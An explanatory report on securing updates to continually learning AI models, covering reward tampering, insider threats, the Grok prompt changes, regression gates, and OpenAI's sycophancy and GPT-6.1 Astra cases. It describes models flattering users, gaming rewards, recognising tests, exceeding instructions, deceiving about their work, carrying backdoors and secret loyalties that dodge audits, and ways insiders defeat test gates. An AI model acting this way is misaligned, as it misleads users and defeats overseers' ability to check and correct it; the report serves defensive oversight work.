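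OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape a model's final behaviour. When choosing them, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether users like the answers and whether the answers fit its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose an edit to that document, and a broad group from different parts of the company approves the final text. This process separates proposing changes from approving them, but it covers only the text. The Model Spec deliberately leaves out the training recipe, so approving it does not settle how much conformity counts in the reward. In the example above, an engineer reversed which reply was preferred without changing the rules.

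Han and colleagues tested a similar change on real users. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and ran each on at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
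| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain for the moderate version is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%, while the gain for the aggressive version is much more certain. The aggressive version became more cheerful in tone and sometimes said goodbye when the user had given no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

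The scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, even though their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts raised the total to 1.3, which cut their combined share to 77%. A safety team that owned only the safety weight would have seen no change in its setting. The owner of the reward function therefore has to approve the whole set of signals, including any new one.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to decide which versions to release, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But those versions had not trained directly on hearts, so the result does not show that the score stays reliable once a model has learned to maximise it. Using the same reward model to train and test the chatbot also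 undermines separation of duties, because anyone who edits the reward model changes both the training goal and the test.

### Who might tamper with the inputs

Banerjee and Aarne identify four groups that might tamper with an AI model. They consider nation-states the most likely, because governments have money, skill and a record of sabotaging industrial and weapons systems, although they risk retaliation if caught. They rate insiders as moderately likely, because employees know the systems and the gaps in monitoring but can go to prison. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because their limited skills would mostly confine them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth group is AI agents whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor, and it would have many opportunities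 at a company that uses AI to automate its research. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware or stealing the weights would pay better.

This ranking covers every stage of training, including pretraining on the public web, so it needs adjusting for a model that a company retrains on its own users' data. Most of the data used after pretraining is private, so a terrorist group has little more access to it than any other user. A foreign government would have to recruit an employee or steal one's credentials, and a misaligned agent would use access that the company had given it. In each case the reviewer sees a request from an authorised account to change an input, just as he would with a dishonest employee. When an AI agent writes the edit, the person directing the agent should count as the edit's author, because otherwise one engineer could have an agent make a change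 and then approve it himself.

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who need particular scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. A sudden jump in AI capability would also give them more to gain from a model that secretly served them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases show that extensive deception is possible in a company whose leaders face too little accountability, but they are little help in estimating how likely an executive is to corrupt a model. Junior researchers and engineers pose a different risk because they work directly with the training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

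Whether engineers or executives pose the greater risk depends on the controls a company already has. Requiring a second person to approve changes restrains a junior engineer, who has no authority over the reviewer, much more than a chief executive, who can order the reviewer to approve a change or can replace the reviewer. A company without this requirement should add it first, because it has many more engineers than executives and any of them might act alone. Once it is in place, executives pose the greater risk. If every approver reports to the same person, that person can still change the model, and may also have the most to gain from its loyalty.

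### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 someone at xAI got around the company's review and changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot with a very large audience on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model along with each user's message. The change did not involve retraining Grok or altering its weights.

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, the modification took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies. Users who asked about unrelated topics, such as business software, received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not name the person responsible or explain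 how they bypassed the review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, to add checks so that employees could not modify a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise is the important one for separation of duties. The company already had a rule that someone should review prompt changes. It apparently lacked a lock that made an unreviewed change impossible.

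xAI had also had an earlier warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. If his account and the later one of an "unauthorized modification" are both right, the same kind of control failed twice in about three months.

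In July, Grok began producing antisemitic replies, some containing Nazi references. This time xAI traced the fault to an update of "an upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised, so the case is better evidence about honest mistakes than about insiders. It does show that requiring approval only for prompt changes is not enough, because code elsewhere in the system can change how a chatbot behaves. Similarly, changing how a score is scaled can change a reward function even when its weights stay fixed.

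The programmer Simon Willison noticed that xAI's published prompt history was also missing a line that the company blamed for the July replies. He attributed the gap to a manual publishing process and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. A log of reward changes should also update automatically, because an insider can leave his own change out of a log that engineers fill in by hand.

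The Grok changes were easier to catch and undo than an edited reward would be. The May instruction was so crude that users noticed it within a day, and removing an instruction takes effect at once. A reward function can shift a model's answers gradually over many training passes, and restoring the old function does not remove what the model has learned.

### Users as unvetted contributors

Training on users' live reactions also lets people the company has never vetted influence the model. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single user with no special access can lastingly change a model's behavior for everyone if the model is trained on user feedback. An insider could therefore influence the model through an ordinary account, without accessing the training system or leaving a trace in its logs.

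A company cannot have a second person approve every piece of user feedback, but it can limit how much any one account counts, set aside sudden bursts of similar feedback, and have a person review a sample of the rest. These rules affect whose opinions train the model, so they need the same protection as the reward function. An engineer who could quietly exempt a few accounts from the limit could use them to steer the model while the feedback appeared to come from the public.

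### Approved inputs can still produce unapproved behaviour

Even if honest reviewers approve every input, the resulting model may do something none of them intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select, and had rewarded playful language. The reward unintentionally gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In a later audit, OpenAI found that the reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets.

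The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. A reviewer could have correctly confirmed that the code limited the reward to one optional personality and still missed that it affected the model's other responses.

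Finding the cause took months. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and did not consider it alarming. It connected the habit to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 launched, when mentions of creatures had become more common. By the time OpenAI found and removed the reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it picked up the habit too. Reading the reward function more carefully in advance might not have helped, because OpenAI found the preference by comparing answers with and without the creature words, and it had to know which words to look for.

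A deliberate attacker can exploit the same weakness. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model inspecting the data fails to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack and the behaviour it produces. They also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalising from its training data, so neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in that data. A second reviewer could read every example and find nothing to reject. The reviewer could still refuse data whose origin can't be traced, but if a trusted colleague supplied the poisoned data, the only remaining evidence would be in the trained checkpoint's behaviour or weights.

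## Testing each checkpoint when small changes add up

Changes that get past the checks on data, rewards and code end up in the next checkpoint. The last place to stop them is a gate between training and serving, where the developer tests the candidate checkpoint and compares its results with an older checkpoint's. The developer then either deploys the candidate or rejects it and keeps serving the old one.

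Cursor promotes a Composer checkpoint if its test suites show no significant regressions. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on a small model that learns from problems it sets itself, describes a more explicit gate of four checks, all on material that was not in the candidate's training data. For example, the candidate must show a statistically significant improvement over the current version, and its accuracy on the held-out tests of every earlier release may not drop by more than five percentage points. A check that nobody has run counts as failed. Without that rule, an insider could get a bad checkpoint promoted by making the relevant test crash.

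### Why test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that a safety evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life. It describes three ways in which CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, could come to differ from its test results:

- **Capability drift.** Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns from them how to exploit those vulnerabilities. An earlier test that found little ability to do so is now wrong.
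- **Erosion of refusals.** Users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a good reason, such as testing their own company's defences. A model that learns from user satisfaction picks up the pattern and refuses less and less.
- **Recognition of tests.** CodeBot learns that formal questions and systematic probing usually come from evaluators, and becomes more cautious when it meets them. Its test results then no longer describe how it treats ordinary users.

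These are thought experiments, but there is some evidence for the last two. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data eroded a model's safety training. Cursor's research lead told Sequoia Capital about models that spot fake environments, which supports the third.

Retesting every checkpoint would reveal capability drift and eroding refusals. It doesn't help with a model that recognises tests, and may make the problem worse. The Oxford initiative warns that if the model also learns from its test conversations, it may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. A developer can keep those conversations out of the training data and test on copies of real requests, which are harder for the model to tell from ordinary use.

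### Thirty-three updates that all pass

Retesting can also miss a gradual decline if the gate compares each candidate only with its predecessor. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the gate rejects a candidate only when its refusal rate is more than 0.5 points below its predecessor's, it will approve every one of these updates.

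| Update | Refusal rate | Fall from predecessor | Fall from approved reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 33 | 95.7% | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Every update passes, but after 33 updates the model complies with 4.3% of harmful requests, up from 1%. This would take just under a week at Cursor's fastest pace. Better measurement would not prevent this, because each update is within the tolerance. The gate has to compare the candidate with the approved reference, the last checkpoint that received a full human review. With perfect measurement and the same tolerance, it would then reject the sixth update, about 30 hours after the review.

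Comparing with the reference also makes the decline much easier to measure. Suppose the developer wants a test at the 5% significance level, which wrongly reports a difference between identical models one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means detecting a real difference four times in five. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

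Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For one step, from 99% to 98.9%, n is about 163,000 prompts. A common shortcut, which uses the starting rate for both models in the numerator, gives 155,000. For the total fall, from 99% to 95.7%, n is only about 370, because the difference is 33 times as large and the formula divides by its square.

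Giving both models the same prompts reduces the labelling that the test needs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that a prompt cannot make one model score worse than the other if both give the same answer, so people need to judge only the disagreements. In the refusal example, if an update only turns refusals into compliance, about 7,900 prompts are enough to detect one step, and the models disagree on about eight of them. If the update instead changes 0.6% of prompts from refusal to compliance and 0.5% the other way, the test needs about 86,000 prompts. In Balachandran's experiments, mostly on classifiers, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled everything. The guarantees do not cover open-ended text that needs a judge, so a developer would first need a reliable rule for deciding what counts as a refusal.

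Random noise also makes small changes hard to detect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave 720 unsafe prompts to the same models twice, grouping the requests differently for processing. Tiny numerical differences changed 0.3% to 1.0% of the decisions to refuse, several times the 0.1-point step in the example. These changes partly cancel out, but in a small test they can easily look like drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

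### Keeping both comparisons

Drug regulators call this kind of decline "bio-creep", in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the one before, but the losses accumulate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software that developers keep updating. One simple policy compares each candidate with the currently approved version, and another compares it with the version regulators first approved. Neither limits the errors that accumulate over many tests. In simulations, policies without such limits regularly let accuracy decline, while policies that controlled errors across the whole sequence limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes.

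A developer needs to compare each candidate with both its immediate predecessor and the last version approved in a full review. Suppose a model's refusal rate has risen from 99% to 99.6% since that review, and the next update cuts it to 98.6%. The candidate passes the comparison with the approved version because it is only 0.4 points lower, but the comparison with its predecessor detects the full one-point drop.

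The reference checkpoint can also gradually get worse. If each full review accepts a fall of 0.5 points and makes the new checkpoint the reference, the score can fall five points over ten reviews. An absolute minimum score, such as 98.5%, prevents this as long as the people who want to release the update cannot lower the minimum.

Feng and colleagues assumed that patients stay similar over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier guarantees against bio-creep depend on this assumption. A coding assistant's users and their requests change as new libraries appear and new customers join, so the developer should rerun the reference on current prompts alongside each candidate. The reference's stored score may come from easier or harder requests.

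### Missed regressions and false alarms

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against promoting a model merely because its tests found no statistically significant regression. With only 400 prompts per model, a test at the 5% level would miss a fall in refusals from 99% to 98% about four times in five. It is safer to promote a candidate only if the results show that any fall is smaller than the tolerance, and otherwise to keep the old checkpoint. If the candidate is exactly as good as the reference, showing this for a tolerance of 0.5 points takes about 4,900 prompts per model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. An automatic gate could run that many in a five-hour cycle.

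Running many tests can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a gate runs 20 independent tests, each of which wrongly fails 1% of harmless updates. A harmless update passes all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the gate flags about 18% of harmless updates. With 34 harmless updates a week, that is about six false alarms, and staff who have to investigate them may start approving flagged updates without looking. Tests that overlap tend to fail together, so the actual false alarm rate would be somewhat lower.

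A developer can lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.05%, which reduces the total to about 1% of harmless updates, but keeping 80% power then takes about 60% more prompts. The developer can instead repeat a failed test on fresh prompts and reject the update only if the second test also fails. This reduces false alarms to about 0.2% of harmless updates, but a regression that a single test would catch 80% of the time is then caught only 64% of the time.

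A gate that raises an alarm whenever any test finds harm needs a correction for multiple testing. A gate that promotes a candidate only if every test shows it is good enough in that test's area does not. Adding tests to this second gate does not make it easier to promote a bad model, because the model still has to pass the test for the area where it is bad. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* separates release safety from harm detection for this reason.

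Errors also accumulate from one update to the next. Balachandran proposes a single error budget for all future promotions, with each update's share inversely proportional to the square of its position in the sequence. If the budget is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The hundredth update, which Cursor could reach in three weeks, then needs three to four times as much evidence as the first.

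### Changes outside the intended area

Developers usually want an update to change something, so a strict limit on total change would block useful updates. Usama and Qadir instead have the developer declare, before training, which kinds of request the update should affect. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the declaration stops anyone from changing it afterwards. Any changed decision on other kinds of request counts as leakage, even if the decision improved.

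The leakage tests mainly used multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. A medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, even though 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. A gate that checked only total accuracy would have recorded a small improvement.

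Anchoring was the most effective remedy in the experiments. It adds a penalty during training when the new model's answers diverge from the old model's on a sample of ordinary prompts. It cut the medical update's leakage from 9.9% to 3.3%. After four successive updates, the model differed from the original on 19.0% of questions outside all four declared areas without anchoring, and on 4.3% with it.

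Usama and Qadir can also add up the certified leakage of each update. If the latest model answers a question differently from the original, at least one update must have changed the answer, so the total drift outside the declared areas cannot exceed the sum. But at 5% per update, the sum no longer limits drift after 20 updates, which Cursor could make in about four days, because it has reached 100%. For the four anchored Qwen updates, the sum gave an upper limit of 12.0% on drift, while comparing the last model directly with the original gave a limit of 5.2%. This is another reason to keep the approved reference and test against it.

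This method cannot certify any update for open-ended chat, because grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even when the model stayed the same. A gate can still check simpler outcomes. *RADE* proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different actions, such as answering, abstaining or passing a request to a person. *RADE* cautions that this measure cannot detect changes in an answer's content if the action stays the same.

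### Proving that a range of weights is safe

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to avoid retesting altogether. They give every weight a lower and an upper limit and prove that any model whose weights stay within those limits still meets a performance requirement on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data with any algorithm. If an update pushes a weight past its limit, the software moves it back, so the guarantee still holds.

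The proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. At the last layer, the calculation gives the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible score for each wrong one. If the right answer still has the highest score, every model within the limits gets that example right.

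The guarantee holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the kind of data that the requirement covers. If users start asking for different things, the guarantee no longer covers their requests. The performance measure must also have a fixed range, as accuracy does, and the activation functions must be monotonic, meaning that a neuron's output never falls as its input rises. Because the test sample is finite, the guaranteed accuracy on it must exceed the requirement by a safety margin. At 95% confidence with N examples, that margin is √(ln 20 / 2N), so a margin of 0.5 percentage points takes about 60,000 examples.

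Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the final part of the image model ResNet18, and on single layers that classify text using the fixed outputs of larger language models. The method often performed as well as existing methods for preserving old skills, which offer no guarantee, but it was sometimes slightly less accurate on the new task. For the text classifiers, it guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task. In some image experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy existing methods achieved in practice, as expected for a worst case.

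The experiments did not update the weights of a large language model. The calculated ranges get looser as a network gets deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The method may suit a small trainable part on top of a frozen model, but it is far from certifying updates to all of Composer 2's trillion weights. The requirement was also an average, so a model that misbehaves only on rare requests could meet it.

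### Staged exposure, stable parts and internal checks

Developers already introduce updated models in stages. In shadow testing, the updated model answers copies of real requests, but users see only the old model's replies. In a canary release, a small share of users get the updated model first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends both, along with automatic criteria for accepting an update or rolling it back.

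A canary release can be quick for a busy product. At 400 million requests a day, 1% of Cursor Tab's traffic is about 167,000 requests an hour. That is enough to measure how often users accept suggestions, but few of those requests will be harmful ones that test whether the model refuses. In shadow testing, users never see the candidate's replies, so they can't react to them. It is also less suited to agents, because a shadow agent can't carry out its actions without affecting the user's files.

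Separating stable parts from adaptable ones is at an earlier stage. The Oxford initiative suggests keeping safety behaviours in components that deployment cannot change, but notes that in current models the same weights hold both safety training and other abilities. Usama and Qadir tested a simple version, in which a router sends a request to the updated model only if another model classifies it as within the update's declared scope. All other requests go to the old model, so there is no leakage. But the router identified only 63% to 77% of the requests that belonged to the update, and 10% to 25% of the intended change was lost. Whoever can edit the router can decide which users get the new model, so the router needs its own gate.

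Checks on internal mechanisms would look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, such as refusal, and test whether they survived an update. The Oxford initiative thinks such checks could run on every batch of updates and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. But today's methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a mechanism as the weights change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls detection from a model's internals sensitive but notes that outside evaluators of closed models cannot use it. For now, the developer's own staff would have to run these checks.

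### Why average behaviour can hide a secret loyalty

Tests cover only what their owners thought to look for, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when its tests failed to stop an update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users. That change affected ordinary conversations, so users soon noticed it. An insider who trains a secret loyalty into a model would want it to appear only when useful.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a narrow secret loyalty to see whether auditors could detect it. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user held extreme views and the act would help a particular politician. They also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations where the user's views were not extreme or the politician was a different one. As a result, the loyalty appeared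 in about 70% of the conversations it was meant for, at most 2.5% of those where the user's views were not extreme, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

Lamerton and Roger tried to keep ordinary behaviour the same by penalising divergence from the original model on everyday chats, and the measured difference on those chats was tiny. Anchoring, which keeps an honest update within its declared scope, works in much the same way, so it can also help to hide a dishonest update.

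The researchers then tried five ways of getting a model to reveal the loyalty, including asking it directly and writing the start of its answer. None worked on any of the trained models unless the auditor knew which politician the model served, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. With the politician's name, the best result for any one method and model was 17%. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name. When auditors knew everything, the results were hard to interpret because the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, also gave loyal-looking replies in many of the agent's audits.

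A test of average behaviour would do badly here. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 meets the condition, and the loyalty appears in 70% of those. It then affects seven conversations in a million, while a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points allows 5,000 in a million. A random test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 7% chance of including a disloyal reply, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 70 such replies.

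Tests of particular areas are better than one overall score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports an experiment in which models were trained on partly harmful medical advice. The overall score would have missed the resulting change because it was concentrated in a few traits. But tests of particular areas can't cover every loyalty a model might have, because an auditor can't list every politician, company and circumstance that a loyalty might involve.

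Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. They asked another model to rate random training conversations for suspicious content, and it picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more of it. The planted examples openly encouraged violence, so subtler ones would probably be harder to find.

### Why trainers should not own the tests

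An insider who both trains the model and controls the gate can be less careful about hiding his changes, because he can add the test prompts to the training data, loosen a tolerance, or replace the approved reference with a checkpoint that has already drifted. He can also rerun the test. If a test catches a bad update 80% of the time, ten attempts on fresh prompts give him an 89% chance of at least one pass. Someone outside the training team should therefore control the prompts, the grading, the thresholds, the reference checkpoint and the number of attempts, and every attempt should go into a log that the trainers can't edit.

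Honest trainers can spoil a test in the same ways. Usama and Qadir simulated an operator who recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five samples and stopped as soon as the update passed. This wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Their method allows continuous checking. For a series of updates, however, its guarantee holds only if no training or promotion decision has depended on the test data, or if the developer uses fresh data or a much stricter threshold. Separate ownership of the tests therefore helps keep the statistics valid as well as guard against fraud.

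Even when the prompts are secret, trainers learn a little about what the tests reward from each pass or failure, and the gate gives a verdict every five hours. Balachandran describes fixed test suites as "exhausted by repeated use". *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set, which makes results comparable over time, and a fresh one. Trainers still need tests for their own work, so the test owners can give them a practice set and keep the release set to themselves.

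Customers can also run their own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses building on a hosted model write down how it may behave in their product, test the areas where a failure would do the most harm, and block any version that falls short. In an exploratory study of several model versions, such targeted tests revealed regressions that did not show up in overall scores. The customer's staff have no part in training the model and don't report to the people who do. But they can refuse an update only if they know the model has changed and the provider still offers the old version.

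## Who signs off on an update

A test result holds back an update only if a person or a program acts on it. The best public record of a bad decision about whether to act is that of GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT in early 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed a problem before the release.

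### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. Staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single candidate and evaluated it.

The April candidate changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's reward for hearts had a similar weakening effect.

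OpenAI's review had several stages:

| Stage | What OpenAI checked | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy |
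| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, in the most capable models and risky new products | Not designed to find flattery |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |

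OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because users in the A/B test had responded well. A week later, it called this the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so readers can't tell who approved the launch or whether the doubtful testers had any way to contest it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. A company that trained a new checkpoint every five hours could have produced about 19 more between the start of the release and the start of the rollback, each learning from users who enjoyed the flattery.

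### User approval in both training and testing

Users' ratings helped to train the update and then helped to justify releasing it. If training makes people approve of a model, the model will do well in an A/B test of approval whether it has become more useful or only more flattering. The review had several stages, but the deciding result came from much the same kind of evidence as the reward.

Suppose that one candidate in ten flatters too much, and that an A/B test passes 90% of the good candidates. If nobody has trained the model on user approval, the test might pass only 30% of the flattering ones. A pass then cuts the chance that a candidate flatters too much from 10% to about 3.6%. If training has optimised approval, the test might pass 90% of the flattering candidates too, and a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

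In that situation, even a vague warning from testers is better evidence than the A/B result. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering candidates and 15% of good ones, their unease raises the chance that a candidate is flattering from 10% to about 31%. OpenAI's testers could not name the fault, but the new reward did not include their judgement.

Moving the decision to another team would not have fixed this, because a separate release manager who trusted the A/B test would probably have approved the update too. Separation of duties therefore requires separate evidence as well as separate people. If both teams rely on the same evidence, an insider could pair a hidden change with one that makes the model more pleasant, which would improve the A/B test results the release team relies on.

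A developer could adopt the rule that no signal in the reward function counts as evidence for release, but this would be harder to keep to than it sounds. One of OpenAI's first responses was to revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. If the company also judged releases by long-term satisfaction, it would again be using the same signal for both training and release, and the problem would take longer to appear. Expert testers' judgements avoid this overlap only as long as the developer doesn't train on them.

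### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

1. It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour at every launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
2. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, who would give direct feedback.
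3. Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
4. It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It was already adding tests for sycophancy.
5. It would better test whether models follow the Model Spec.
6. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

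One promise lets an approver block a launch because of the model's behaviour, and most of the others give the approver better information. None of the promises specifies who the approver is, so the person who wants an update released might still be the one who weighs the testers' doubts.

As a remedy for a badly weighted reward, OpenAI also said that it would let users choose between several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, which gave reviewers another reward to check, and that reward spread goblin metaphors through ChatGPT's answers.

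### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

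In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. Sixteen months after promising to treat deceptive behaviour as a reason to block a launch, it held back a major model because of such behaviour. The decision also had a commercial cost. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want in an agent but OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

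The measurements in this case were bad, so it does not test the harder half of the promise, which is to block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the measurements look good. This was also a planned major release, so OpenAI could take more time over it than anyone can over an update every few hours. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not establish that she had the authority to make it, or that nobody above her could have overruled it.

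In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

### A veto for each senior reviewer

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the shelving. The guidelines would require structured safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. OpenAI would like these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it can't yet make them that rigorous.

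*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI approves a training run. The training team argues that the run is safe. Another team member then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must answer the report. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, training pauses automatically. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice.

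This is closer to separation of duties than anything in OpenAI's 2025 promises, because it names approvers and gives each of them the power to refuse. The research leader has an interest in the run going ahead, but he can't approve it without the other two. The dissent report also helps with a weakness of ordinary review, where anyone who raises a fault has to volunteer to delay everyone else, because its author is assigned to find faults.

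The procedure has limits as a defence against insiders. All three leaders work under the same chief executive, and the dissenter belongs to the same organisation as the trainers. The guidelines also concern frontier training runs, which may not include a modest round of post-training like the one behind the April 2025 update.

### Comparing the possible signatories

The table compares five candidates for approving an update. The last column assumes Cursor's fastest pace, about 34 updates a week.

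| Signatory | What the signature attests | What the signer can see | Ability to refuse at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | The update contains the changes the team intended | Everything, including the reason for each change | Has time, but wants the update released |
| Separate release team | The tested file is the one going out, and its results are within the limits | Test results, the change log and perhaps the code | Good, with enough staff and a different manager |
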